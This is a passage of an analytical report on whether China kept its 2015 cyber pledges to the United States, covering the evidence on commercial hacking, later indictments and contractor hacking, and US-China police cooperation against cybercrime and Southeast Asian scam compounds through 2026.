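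This is one reason why comparing the months before and after September 25 cannot isolate the effect of the deal. If hackers went quiet because the presidents were about to meet, their restraint would count as part of the period before the deal, and the diplomacy would look useless. The comparison could also make the diplomacy look more effective than it was, if hackers were already going quiet for other reasons.

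The size of the effect also depends on what would have happened without a deal. The Cipher Brief's figures fall from 60 in February 2013 to 24 in September 2015, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, the number would have reached roughly 15 in May 2016. The real number was under five, so the deal might have reduced it by about ten. But FireEye dates the decline from the middle of 2014. A straight line from 60 in June 2014 to 24 in September 2015 falls by 2.4 a month and reaches about 5 by May 2016, which would leave no further decline to attribute to the deal. Both estimates are crude, and we can't observe what China would have done without the agreement.

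The last months on the chart are also the least reliable. Fortune cites an IBM study in which the average breach took 201 days to detect. At that rate, when FireEye published its report, victims would not yet have noticed intrusions that began after early December 2015. The blog emptywheel raised the possibility at the time that the recent numbers would rise as more companies called FireEye in. They do not seem to have risen much. A year later, Porter still described the theft of American intellectual property as close to zero.

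### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye and most outside experts emphasised Xi Jinping's reorganisation of the military as the explanation. The Cipher Brief describes Chinese hackers as famous for moonlighting, and says that some groups robbed Chinese companies as well as American ones. FireEye's sample includes a theft from a privately held Chinese conglomerate. A government seems unlikely to have ordered that, and a president fighting corruption would want it to stop. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that ending the thefts did little harm to China as a country but was "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units".

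The dates only partly fit this explanation. Xi's anti-corruption campaign began before the decline, but the army did not put its cyber forces into a new Strategic Support Force until December 31, 2015, when the decline was nearly over. A FireEye manager suggested to FCW that the upheaval might have produced an "administrative lull". If so, intrusions could rise again once staff had settled into their new posts.

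American exposure and indictments may have worked through the same campaign. Goldsmith (2016), who had been sceptical of the deal, argued in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* that the United States had helped Xi discipline his own officers by telling him what they were doing. He saw this as closer to cooperation than to coercion. Exposure alone achieved little at first. The monthly count of intrusions stayed high for more than a year after Mandiant named Unit 61398 in February 2013. It began to fall around the time of the indictments in May 2014, and *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that by 2016 the unit seemed "largely out of business". The five indicted officers were unlikely to be tried in the United States, so the charges probably mattered because of their effect on people's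 careers in China.

Sanger also reported that the unit's hackers had moved to other military, private and intelligence units. American intelligence officials told him that much of the hacking had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies, which could argue that they were stealing national security secrets. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, another American security firm, dates the change to about 2015. His Senate testimony, *Big Hacks & Big Tech* (Meyers, 2024), describes a move from military units to commercial contractors working with the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service. This transfer can't explain a 90% fall unless the new hackers were less active, slower to start or better at hiding.

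Better concealment explains some of the decline. One group in FireEye's study replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of those it used most often. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, who had just become FireEye's chief executive, told Fortune, "We're not missing it," but he had a business interest in saying so. The heads of the NSA and the CIA also reported a decline, which is more persuasive because spy agencies can watch foreign hackers without relying on alerts from customers' networks. Porter acknowledged that Chinese groups might have become stealthier, but he didn't believe that theft on the old scale could have continued without any victim or security company noticing.

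The remaining possibility is that the hackers moved to other countries. The 25 places outside the United States where FireEye recorded compromises do not include Russia, Mongolia or Vietnam, where Chinese hackers were becoming more active. A group that switched from an American oil company to a Russian ministry would therefore have disappeared from FireEye's chart. CrowdStrike saw Chinese hackers spying on Russian military targets and the Mongolian mining industry. The Russian firm Kaspersky Lab told Dark Reading that attacks on Russian targets had risen by 300% in two months, while Chinese-speaking groups had gone completely silent in the United States and Britain.

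Kaspersky's observation is some of the best evidence that the deal had an effect, because the hackers went quiet in the two countries that had just obtained pledges from Xi. Kaspersky is also a Russian company with no obvious reason to favor Obama. But Porter includes Russia among the countries that had signed mutual cyber restrictions with China, and attacks there increased, which suggests that pledges alone did not hold hackers back.

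Most likely, military reform and American pressure started the decline in 2014, the approaching summit sped it up, and the deal helped keep the number of intrusions low. The Cipher Brief wrote that the agreement "locked in a trend". Joint work against criminals hardly appears in any of these explanations. Its one visible contribution was giving officials a regular occasion to complain. Suzanne Spaulding, who led an American delegation to the cyber talks in Beijing in June 2016, told MIT Technology Review that the Americans repeated the importance of the theft pledge "every time we talk".

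### CrowdStrike's alarm and the private monitors

CrowdStrike's findings in October 2015 were much gloomier. Its software had detected and blocked Chinese attempts to enter five American technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies since the deal (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). The first attempt came on September 26, the day after the announcement, while Xi was still in the United States. CrowdStrike's timeline, which was not exhaustive, listed 11 attempts in three weeks (Addady, 2015, *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*). CrowdStrike attributed them to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, partly because of a program called Derusbi, which other analysts had found in attacks on a defence contractor and a health insurer.

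FireEye's spokesman replied that it was "premature" to call this economic espionage. Galante later said that CrowdStrike had looked for signs of live malware, while FireEye wanted evidence of an operator with "fingers on keyboard" entering a network. CrowdStrike's account describes intrusions that it detected and prevented, which suggests more simply that it counted attempts, including blocked ones, while FireEye counted only successes. If so, better American defences would have lowered FireEye's count even if the Chinese hackers had been trying just as hard.

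emptywheel's *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) pointed out another weakness in CrowdStrike's evidence. The pledge prohibits theft for commercial advantage, and if the software stopped the hackers before they took anything, nobody could know how they would have used it. Governments have many non-commercial reasons to break into a technology company, such as planting a back door in its products. Even a drug company may be a security target, since the State Department had listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure.

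The two governments had arranged no inspections, so these companies became the deal's monitors largely by accident. Porter thinks they did the job rather well, because publishing the broad trend kept a few ambiguous incidents from dominating American politics. He thinks private firms should inform the public and leave accusations of breach to governments. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who studies international relations, told Sanger that "Treaties are not verifiable in the cyberarena", because the same code can be harmless or a weapon, and suggested making rules about targets. A security firm can see which target a hacker chose, but it usually can't see who received the files, and the 2015 pledge depended on who received them.

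Galante acknowledged that FireEye saw "one part of a much longer chain" and was reluctant to equate a compromise with economic espionage. Even prosecutors with subpoenas have trouble seeing the rest of the chain. The charges against Unit 61398 implied that stolen SolarWorld files went to one or more Chinese companies exporting solar products to America, but one scholar told MIT Technology Review that about 400 firms fit that description.

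The firms monitoring Chinese intrusions also sold protection against them. CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch told Fortune (2015) that some customers had taken the deal as a reason to worry less about Chinese hackers, and that the company published its findings to correct them. Publishing may have been a public service, but it also helped sales. FireEye reported a decline in Chinese activity, which hurt its business. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about 10% of its staff, and its executives blamed the decline. Its report is somewhat more credible because it went against the firm's commercial interest, although Mandia also welcomed the decline as a sign that his 2013 exposé had worked.

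### Commercial theft in court, 2017 to 2018

FireEye had seen no data leave a victim's network since the deal, but American prosecutors later said some had. In November 2017 they unsealed charges against three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, for hacking the rating firm Moody's, the German manufacturer Siemens and Trimble, an American maker of satellite-navigation equipment. The files taken from Trimble concerned a new product to make phones' location data more accurate, and prosecutors said the files would have helped a competitor. The Trimble theft allegedly ran from December 2015 to March 2016, beginning within three months of Xi's promise not to support this kind of theft.

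FireEye may have observed the same intrusion. Porter mentions that a group called APT3 compromised a satellite technology company in early 2016, and in 2017 other researchers connected APT3 with Boyusec and the Ministry of State Security. The indictment, however, did not mention the Chinese government. China broke the pledge if the three men were working for the ministry, but if they were stealing from Trimble for themselves, the case fell under the other commitment, to help with investigations. American officials said they had asked Beijing for that help and received no meaningful response.

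By then the Trump administration was building a trade case. In August 2017 it opened an investigation into China's practices on technology and intellectual property (Morrison, *China’s Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*). In the memorandum ordering tariffs the following March (Federal Register, 2018), the president found that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies. He said the thefts served scientific progress, military modernisation and economic development, grouping together the military and economic purposes that Obama had spent years trying to separate.

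To show that the intrusions had a commercial purpose, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) relied mainly on experts who had concluded that Chinese cyber theft aligned with the country's industrial policy. This is suggestive, since Beijing publishes long lists of the technologies it wants, and hackers repeatedly broke into companies that had them. But those lists include aircraft, satellites and advanced chips, which any air force would want too. USTR was also preparing tariffs, so it was not a neutral judge.

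Independent researchers, who had no tariffs to justify, came to a similar view. In September 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) with American and German partners. *Hacking for ca$h* compared China's conduct with its pledges to Australia, the United States and Germany, using public reporting and interviews with officials and security companies, and judged that China was clearly or probably in breach in every case. Segal (2018), in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, concluded that China's conduct should now be judged by the damage to American economic interests, not by the number of attacks. He thought Beijing might settle for fewer operations with higher impact. That is plausible, but judging compliance by damage is even harder, because outsiders can at least count attacks.

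Two more indictments followed that autumn, and one is better evidence than the other. In October, prosecutors charged ten people, including two officers from a provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security, over a plan to steal the design of an airliner engine. A Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar engine at the time, so the commercial motive looks strong. But the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before Xi made his promise, so the case illustrates what the pledge was meant to stop but can't show whether he kept it.

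The December case is much harder for Beijing to explain, because some of the targets, such as packaging companies, would be of little use to an air force. Prosecutors charged two men who, they said, worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau and were still hacking in 2018. Their group broke into companies that manage other companies' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries, including banking and mining businesses. Australian journalists had already described this campaign, known as "Cloud Hopper", and blamed the ministry for it, according to *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (2018).

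China denied the accusations throughout. In 2016 the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that China opposed commercial cyber espionage "in all forms", as Carrier Management reported. When an American official accused China of violating the deal in November 2018, she said that the charge lacked any factual basis, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. Later that month a ministry spokesman responded to the latest American trade report by recommending a Chinese government white paper on how firmly China protects intellectual property, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*. These replies were easy to make and conceded nothing, but they preserved the principle against stealing for companies, since no Chinese official defended the practice.

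### Hackers for hire

The contractors that Meyers described became much easier to understand in February 2024, when somebody posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai security company, on a website for programmers. The files included contracts, sales material and years of chat messages in which employees complained about their pay. i-Soon sold stolen data and hacking tools to police forces, state security bureaus and the army. In many ways it was an ordinary struggling supplier, competing for government business and worrying about late payments.

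In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The company had allegedly worked for at least 43 police and state security bureaus. Its fee was the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a bureau ordered a particular target, and sometimes i-Soon hacked someone on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

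Almost none of this was the commercial cyber espionage that the pledge covered. The customers mostly wanted information on dissidents, journalists, religious groups and foreign ministries. But the i-Soon case does show that the phrase "knowingly support" does little to restrain a market like this one. If the contractor chooses the victim and offers the stolen data afterwards, no official has supported the break-in before it happens, but the official who buys the data is still paying for the next one.

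The same people can also steal for themselves. In July 2020 American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies around the world for ten years, sometimes for the Ministry of State Security and sometimes for their own profit. If American investigators had asked for Chinese help against them as common thieves, the ministry would have had to hand over its own suppliers. This is a more serious problem for the proposal to cooperate against non-state actors than false flags or faulty attribution, because it can arise even when both governments know who the offender is.

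Meyers traces several of the most capable Chinese groups to private contractors, including one that CrowdStrike calls Aquatic Panda and that prosecutors identify with i-Soon. Chinese law helps supply these groups with software flaws. Rules from 2021 require any unknown flaw discovered in a hacking competition to be reported to the authorities within 48 hours, and Meyers believes that knowledge of these flaws probably reaches the intelligence services. Xi may have cleaned up the army's freelance hacking in 2015, but freelance hacking continued, with better organisation and for a different ministry.

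### Spying and preparing for war

The most alarming Chinese operations of recent years did not break the 2015 pledge. The hackers known as Volt Typhoon, which Meyers calls Vanguard Panda, entered American infrastructure companies through firewalls and other devices at the edge of their networks, where security software detects little. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had been inside the networks of some victims, in sectors such as energy, water and transport, for at least five years. These networks held little of value to spies, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt services in a war or a major crisis. Meyers calls this "preparation of the battlespace", a military phrase.

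This may have started while the commercial thefts were at their lowest. Sanger reported in 2016 that American officials had kept finding malware in power grids and mobile phone networks after the deal. They didn't know whether it was there to collect information, to shut things down, or both. So a government could keep its promise about trade secrets while hackers, whether its own or someone else's, gained access to power grids. An American official looking only at FireEye's chart would have missed this and thought that things were going very well.

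Salt Typhoon was a more familiar kind of espionage. In 2024 Chinese hackers got into at least nine American telecommunications companies, by the White House's count, where they could collect call records and listen to some conversations involving politicians. It was a major intelligence success, and the rules Washington had insisted on in 2015 did not prohibit it. Contractors were involved here too, and in January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan for taking part.

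Beijing answered with accusations of its own. In 2024 China's computer virus centre published reports claiming that the US had invented Volt Typhoon to frighten Congress into spending more. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA officers on a wanted list for cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, much as the FBI had issued wanted posters for the five Chinese officers in 2014. China may have responded differently in private. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission and a warning.

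If they were right, these intrusions serve as a threat over Taiwan, and no amount of goodwill on crime is likely to remove them. Such a threat is useful because the other side can't be sure of getting rid of it. It also makes cooperation on AI misuse harder, because an American official who receives a Chinese warning about a criminal's malware in a power station must wonder how the Chinese came to be looking there.

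### How long the restraint lasted

Counting only commercial theft, the quiet period lasted about two years. In June 2017 Porter still saw almost no theft of plainly civilian technology. He did see more collection of business intelligence, probably to help Chinese companies in negotiations, and this already came close to what the pledge prohibited. In November 2018, Bloomberg reported, the NSA's Rob Joyce said China's behaviour had worsened "in the last year", which puts the change at around the end of 2017. CrowdStrike independently ranked China as the most active state behind intrusions in the first half of 2018.

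It is less certain when the restraint ended than when it began. FireEye's monthly figures stop in May 2016, Joyce gave no numbers, and CrowdStrike's ranking included spying that the pledge allowed. Joyce also said in the same remarks that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since the deal. It is also unclear why the restraint ended. It began to weaken after the American trade investigation opened but before the tariffs, so the trade dispute may have helped to end it. The timing also fits the theory that the lull was administrative, and that hackers resumed work once their new employers had organised them.

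There is no good evidence that it returned. USTR reported in May 2024 that China had "become more aggressive", particularly through cyber intrusions. In the summer of 2025, CrowdStrike linked a group it calls Murky Panda, also known as Silk Typhoon, to more than a dozen cases since late spring, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike warns of uptick in Silk Typhoon attacks this summer*. CrowdStrike found that targeted intrusions by Chinese groups increased 38% in 2025 as a whole, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026).

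Chinese hackers targeted technology companies more than any other industry between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of CrowdStrike's latest report. Chinese groups accounted for more than 58% of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions, and CrowdStrike (2026) lists intellectual property among their apparent interests. One campaign by Murky Panda, which tried common passwords on large numbers of accounts, affected more than 340 American organisations. That figure isn't comparable with FireEye's five a month, because it counts affected organisations rather than active compromises. A technology company is also an even more ambiguous target in 2026 than in 2015, since it may hold government email, military software and a highly valuable commercial AI model on the same network.

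Visible Chinese break-ins at American companies almost certainly fell steeply between 2014 and 2016. American and Russian firms observed the drop, as did American intelligence agencies. The low level probably lasted until about the end of 2017. It is doubtful that China ever fully complied, given what prosecutors say happened at Trimble in the first winter after the promise. No one knows how much of the drop the promise caused, and the figures are consistent with it having caused none.

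## Police cooperation against cybercrime and online scams

The 2015 US-China promise to help with each other's cybercrime investigations should be easier to judge than the promise about theft. Police can count requests, arrests and suspects handed over without having to determine why a hacker copied a file.

### Four meetings and a hotline

The ministerial dialogue on cybercrime met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, and its successor met once, in October 2017. Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, co-chaired all four meetings.

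At the first meeting, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two sides agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should respond. They also planned a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a hypothetical incident to learn who on the other side can do what. China wanted a seminar on terrorists' use of technology, and the United States wanted exchanges between network defense experts. Seminars on both topics took place in China within a year.

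The exercise took place in April 2016. In the *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016) from the June meeting, the two sides called it "informative and effective" and decided to hold another before their next meeting. The outcomes of the December meeting do not mention a second exercise.

The hotline took longer. The presidents promised it in September 2015, officials agreed on its scope and procedures the following June, and it opened in December 2016. Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* (2016) noted that officials listed temporary email addresses as a key achievement in the meantime. These addresses mattered because the two police forces needed a way to contact each other before they could do much else together.

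By the end of 2016 the dialogue was becoming more practical. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) mentions a joint status report for assessing cooperation on individual cases. The two sides also proposed to regularly exchange malware samples and malicious internet addresses and to tell each other whether the information was useful, which would have revealed if either side was sending only worthless material.

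The crimes they chose to work on changed from one meeting to the next:

| Meeting | Crimes chosen for joint work |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Child exploitation, theft of trade secrets, fraud, terrorist use of technology |
| June 2016 | Theft of intellectual property for commercial gain (the priority), child pornography, terrorist use of technology, email fraud and phishing, online gun sales |
| December 2016 | Hacking and fraud (the focus), child pornography, terrorist use of the internet, drug and gun sales on hidden websites |
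| October 2017 | Fraud, hacking, terrorist use of the internet, child pornography |

The first two lists of crimes for joint police work included theft of trade secrets, but later lists did not name it separately. This may be only a change in drafting, since both governments still repeated their own promise not to steal trade secrets, and "hacking" could include theft by others. But trade secret theft was the crime most likely to lead an investigator to a Chinese state employee. Child abuse images and fraud were on every list, and neither government has any reason to protect the people responsible.

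### Few arrests and a disputed culprit

None of the four outcome documents names a case, a suspect or an arrest. Guo said in December 2016 that the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016), but there is little public evidence of them.

The best-known arrests came before the first meeting. In October 2015 the Washington Post reported that China had quietly detained a handful of hackers shortly before Xi's visit, at the request of the United States, which suspected them of stealing commercial secrets. American officials wanted public trials, which would have shown that Beijing was serious and revealed some evidence, but no such trials became public.

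China also claimed to have solved the theft of the American government's personnel files. During the December 2015 meeting, Xinhua reported that the two sides had discussed the breach and that an investigation had found that it was a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. The Post reported that China had arrested people for it, but American officials could not tell whether they were the culprits. Personnel files are extremely valuable to a spy agency, and nobody has reported seeing these for sale, though a criminal would presumably have sold them. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, publicly blamed the Chinese government.

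China's version could be true, since a contractor may have done the work. But the episode shows how a government can use police cooperation to close an awkward case. If Beijing says it has caught the criminals but releases neither names nor evidence, the Americans can't check the claim, and they look ungrateful if they keep complaining.

American investigators caught one man with a possible link to the breach, without China's help. In August 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a malware dealer from Shanghai, when he flew to Los Angeles for a conference. He had supplied a rare program that security researchers had also connected to the breach of the personnel files. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy over attacks on American companies, but prosecutors never charged him over that breach.

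The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity but kept most of the old one's contents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, both sides reaffirmed in October 2017 everything agreed at the three earlier rounds and kept the hotline, so the cooperation continued under a new president, at least formally. But cybercrime was now third on the list of topics, after deportations and drugs, and the two sides wrote that they intended to make enough progress "to make possible another Dialogue in 2018".

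The 2018 meeting never took place, and neither government publicly explained why. The month after the October meeting, American prosecutors charged the three Boyusec hackers without any useful help from Beijing. The tariff dispute that followed is the obvious explanation, but American officials also had little to show for two years of meetings, which would have made another hard to justify. In August 2022, China formally suspended cooperation on crime and legal assistance after a dispute over Taiwan.

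### Why requests get stuck

The United States and China have no extradition treaty. American courts and officials would have trouble sending anyone into a legal system that uses torture and the death penalty and lacks independent judges. Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. An American indictment of someone living in China therefore mainly limits where that person can travel.

Each country can still ask the other for evidence under a 2000 agreement on mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for help in a criminal case. Either may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law or if it considers the offence political. At the June 2016 meeting, both sides acknowledged that they needed more people and resources for this kind of work, which suggests a backlog of requests. Since 2018, Chinese law has also forbidden people and companies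 in China to give evidence to foreign authorities without the government's approval.

Differences between Chinese and American criminal law are manageable in fraud cases, but they matter a great deal in cases about speech. Chinese police can detain someone for spreading rumours online, while the American constitution protects most rumours. When China asks for the name behind an anonymous account, American officials may not be able to tell from the request whether the account belongs to a swindler or a critic of the Communist Party. If they refuse too often, China has less reason to answer American requests.

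Guo Wengui, a Chinese property tycoon who fled to New York, was both a dissident and a fraudster. China accused him of bribery and fraud, while he accused senior Chinese officials of corruption and became a celebrity among opponents of the Communist Party. In 2017, Chinese security officers visited him in New York to persuade him to go home, and the FBI confronted them. American officials had good reason not to hand him over, but in July 2024 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding his own followers.

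Chinese officers have also bypassed the legal procedure. In 2014 the Ministry of Public Security started Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring home people accused of economic crimes. Some of the targets are corrupt officials, and some have come home in ways the United States accepted. Yang Xiuzhu, who was first on China's list of 100 most-wanted fugitives, gave up her American asylum claim and flew back in November 2016. In other cases, Chinese officers and people they hired have threatened fugitives and their families.

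The first Fox Hunt trial concerned the pursuit of Xu Jin, a former Wuhan official who lived in New Jersey. His pursuers flew his elderly father from China to pass on a warning. Later, two men left a note at the house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. In June 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign, including Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant working as a private detective, who said he thought he was working for a private company. Trump pardoned McMahon in November 2025.

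In the October 2017 agreement, both sides promised to act on fugitives only with "respect for each other's sovereignty and laws". The promise did not stop the campaign against Xu, much of which took place in 2017 and 2018.

Fox Hunt is particularly damaging because the Ministry of Public Security, which runs it, also represents China in police cooperation. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 of the ministry's officers with harassing Chinese dissidents through fake social media accounts. Even when police in both countries agree that a suspect is a fraudster, an FBI agent who sends the ministry the suspect's address has to consider what else it might do with the information.

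### Scam compounds

Fraud gangs have since become the main criminal enemy the two countries share. In parts of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, they run guarded compounds where workers defraud strangers online. Many of the workers answered false job advertisements and can't leave. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that the gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia.

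The typical scheme is called "pig-butchering", after the practice of fattening an animal before slaughter. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes how a scammer befriends or courts a victim online, boasts about profits from cryptocurrency, and helps the victim open an account on a fake investment platform. The victim sees imaginary gains and may borrow from relatives to put in more, although the gang already has the money.

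The US Treasury put American losses to scam operations based in Southeast Asia at $10 billion or more in 2024, up 66% in a year. By April 2026 the FBI had warned almost 9,000 people about such schemes and estimated that this had saved them $562 million, or more than $60,000 each. China's Ministry of Public Security put losses from telephone and online fraud at 35.4 billion yuan, about $5 billion, in 2020. Both countries lose a lot, but these figures can't show which loses more, because they cover different years and different crimes, and the Chinese one includes fraud committed from inside China. Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026) reports that a single gang that preyed on elderly people is suspected of handling more than 6 billion yuan, or about $888 million.

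China clearly takes the threat of online scams seriously, judging by the money and police time it has spent on them. It has put far more police work into fighting scams than into any American request about hackers. Since 2023, joint operations with Myanmar have broken up four criminal gangs in the border region of Kokang, and in January 2026 China executed 11 members of one of them. In the first nine months of 2026, countries including Cambodia, Laos and Thailand arrested more than 20,000 fraud suspects and sent them to China, according to Xinhua.

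But this effort may have made things worse for Americans. In July 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued that China goes after the compounds that rob Chinese citizens, which gives gangs a reason to rob Americans instead. The FBI's co-deputy director, Andrew Bailey, has described gangs that "do not distinguish victims based on citizenship or beliefs", in China National News' *Chinese criminal enterprises linked to scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond*. Both can be true, because a gang can be indifferent to nationality and still avoid the victims whose police are most dangerous. China's focus need not reflect ill will, since American prosecutors also concentrate on gangs that rob Americans.

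The two governments mostly agree about who the criminals are. Bailey said the FBI had found clear links between the compounds and Chinese criminal groups, but no evidence that members of the Chinese government operated or directed them. He described the gangs as financially motivated. American officials have almost never been able to say the same about the Chinese hackers they charge.

### The Prince Group: the coins and the man

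Chen Zhi was born in China, became a Cambodian citizen and built Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property and banking. American prosecutors say it was also one of Asia's largest criminal organisations. According to The Star's *Unmasked* (2026), they filed an indictment in New York on October 8, 2025, and unsealed it six days later. They accused Chen of conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering and of running forced-labour compounds across Cambodia. Two of the sites allegedly had 1,250 phones controlling 76,000 social media accounts. Prosecutors also alleged that Chen and his associates bribed officials to avoid police raids. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on him and his companies the day the indictment was unsealed.

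The United States also filed to keep 127,271 bitcoins already in its custody, then worth about $15 billion, in what the Department of Justice called its largest forfeiture action ever. Prosecutors did not explain how they had obtained the private keys, the secret numbers needed to move the coins.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, which had earlier accused Washington of inventing Volt Typhoon, offered an explanation in a November 2025 report on LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business linked to Chen. On December 29, 2020, someone emptied LuBian's wallets of about 127,000 bitcoins. A bitcoin key should contain 256 random bits, which makes it impossible to guess. LuBian's software used only 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. Chen and LuBian sent messages through the bitcoin network asking the thief to return the money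 and offering a reward. The coins hardly moved until the summer of 2024, when they went to addresses that a private blockchain-analysis company identifies as belonging to the US government.

The Chinese centre argued that ordinary thieves would have spent the coins, that holding them instead suggested a "state-level hacking organisation", and that the United States might have taken them in 2020. It also disputed that all the coins were criminal proceeds, tracing about 17,800 to mining.

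Most of the technical account is convincing, and American researchers had already found the weak keys and the 2020 theft. The accusation against Washington is weaker, because the coins' movements show that someone took them and that the US government later had them, but not that the US government was the thief. Investigators could have caught the thief or got the keys from an informant. Until Washington explains how it got the coins, a Chinese official can describe the largest American success against the scam gangs as a robbery. An American executive order of March 2025 makes it look more like one, because it puts forfeited bitcoin into a national reserve.

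Although the United States had the coins, China got custody of Chen. Cambodia arrested him and two associates on January 6, 2026, and sent him to China at Beijing's request, having revoked his Cambodian citizenship the month before. Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States. Police in Beijing had set up a task force on Prince Group in 2020, five years before the American indictment. *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Cambodia also handed over Liu Ren, an alleged member of Chen's inner circle, in June 2026. Chinese police say Liu's group ran gambling websites that aggressively recruited Chinese customers.

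China formally arrested Chen on July 6. Prosecutors then dropped an accusation of concealing criminal proceeds and added copyright infringement and intentional injury (Zhang, 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*). Intentional injury can carry the death penalty in the worst cases. American prosecutors still want custody of Chen but have no realistic way to get it, and his execution would also end any chance of his telling them about the bribes or the bitcoins.

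Two police forces pursued the same gang separately, and then their governments competed for the suspect and the money. Neither government has described any joint work on the case, so it shouldn't be called cooperation. Prince Group still lost its founder and a fortune within three months, which shows that parallel enforcement can hurt criminals without trust between the governments. It helps victims less, because the records of who lost what are now divided between two legal systems that don't readily share them.

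China and Britain are also competing for seized assets. In October 2026 a Tianjin court accepted a case to confiscate nearly 62,000 bitcoins that British police had seized, according to Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case*. The coins are connected to Qian Zhimin, a Chinese fraudster imprisoned in Britain. At the price in that report, roughly $82,000 a coin, Chen's bitcoins would be worth about $10.5 billion. Governments have agreements for sharing forfeited money, but few disputes over stolen property have involved sums this large.

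### Dubai and the new working groups

Three months after Chen's transfer, the two countries did work together. In late April 2026, police in Dubai arrested 275 people at nine scam centres in an operation with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security, and Thai police arrested one more. American prosecutors charged six people, two of whom were still at large. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Zhou's *US and China in 'unprecedented' cooperation against scam centres in Dubai* reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had called the cooperation "unprecedented".

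The operation succeeded: hundreds of suspects are in custody and nine centres have closed, a much better result than anything the 2015 dialogue made public. But China's part is hard to assess, because the American announcement names the Chinese ministry in its first sentence without describing what it did. By contrast, it credits Dubai's police with a parallel investigation, Thai police with catching a key suspect and Meta with critical information. Dubai led the operation, according to Emirates247's *Dubai Police bust international fraud network in joint operation* (2026).

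The circumstances also made cooperation unusually easy. The arrests took place in a third country with a capable police force, and most of the suspects came from Southeast Asia. Neither China nor the United States had to hand over a citizen, let foreign officers make arrests at home, or trust the other's courts. Cooperation would be harder against a gang with a protector in a Chinese city.

The FBI's contacts with the ministry have since become regular. *Exclusive-Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (Winter, 2026) describes four working groups, on cyber fraud, violent crimes against children, drugs and fugitives. Patel said that the two sides visit each other in alternate months and talk daily. The old dialogue took nine months to set up temporary email addresses. The FBI also gave larger figures for Dubai than it had in April: 300 arrests, $300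 million seized and thousands of trafficked workers freed. The extra results may have come from follow-up work, but the April announcement had no figures for money or freed workers.

The two countries have also exchanged fugitives. In the first half of 2026, the United States handed China two suspects, one accused of drug trafficking and the other of kidnapping and murdering Chinese citizens abroad, and China returned an American fugitive wanted for violent crimes, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026). All three were accused of clearly nonpolitical crimes. Three people is a small number, but the receiving country can easily verify each transfer, and the transfers happened without an extradition treaty.

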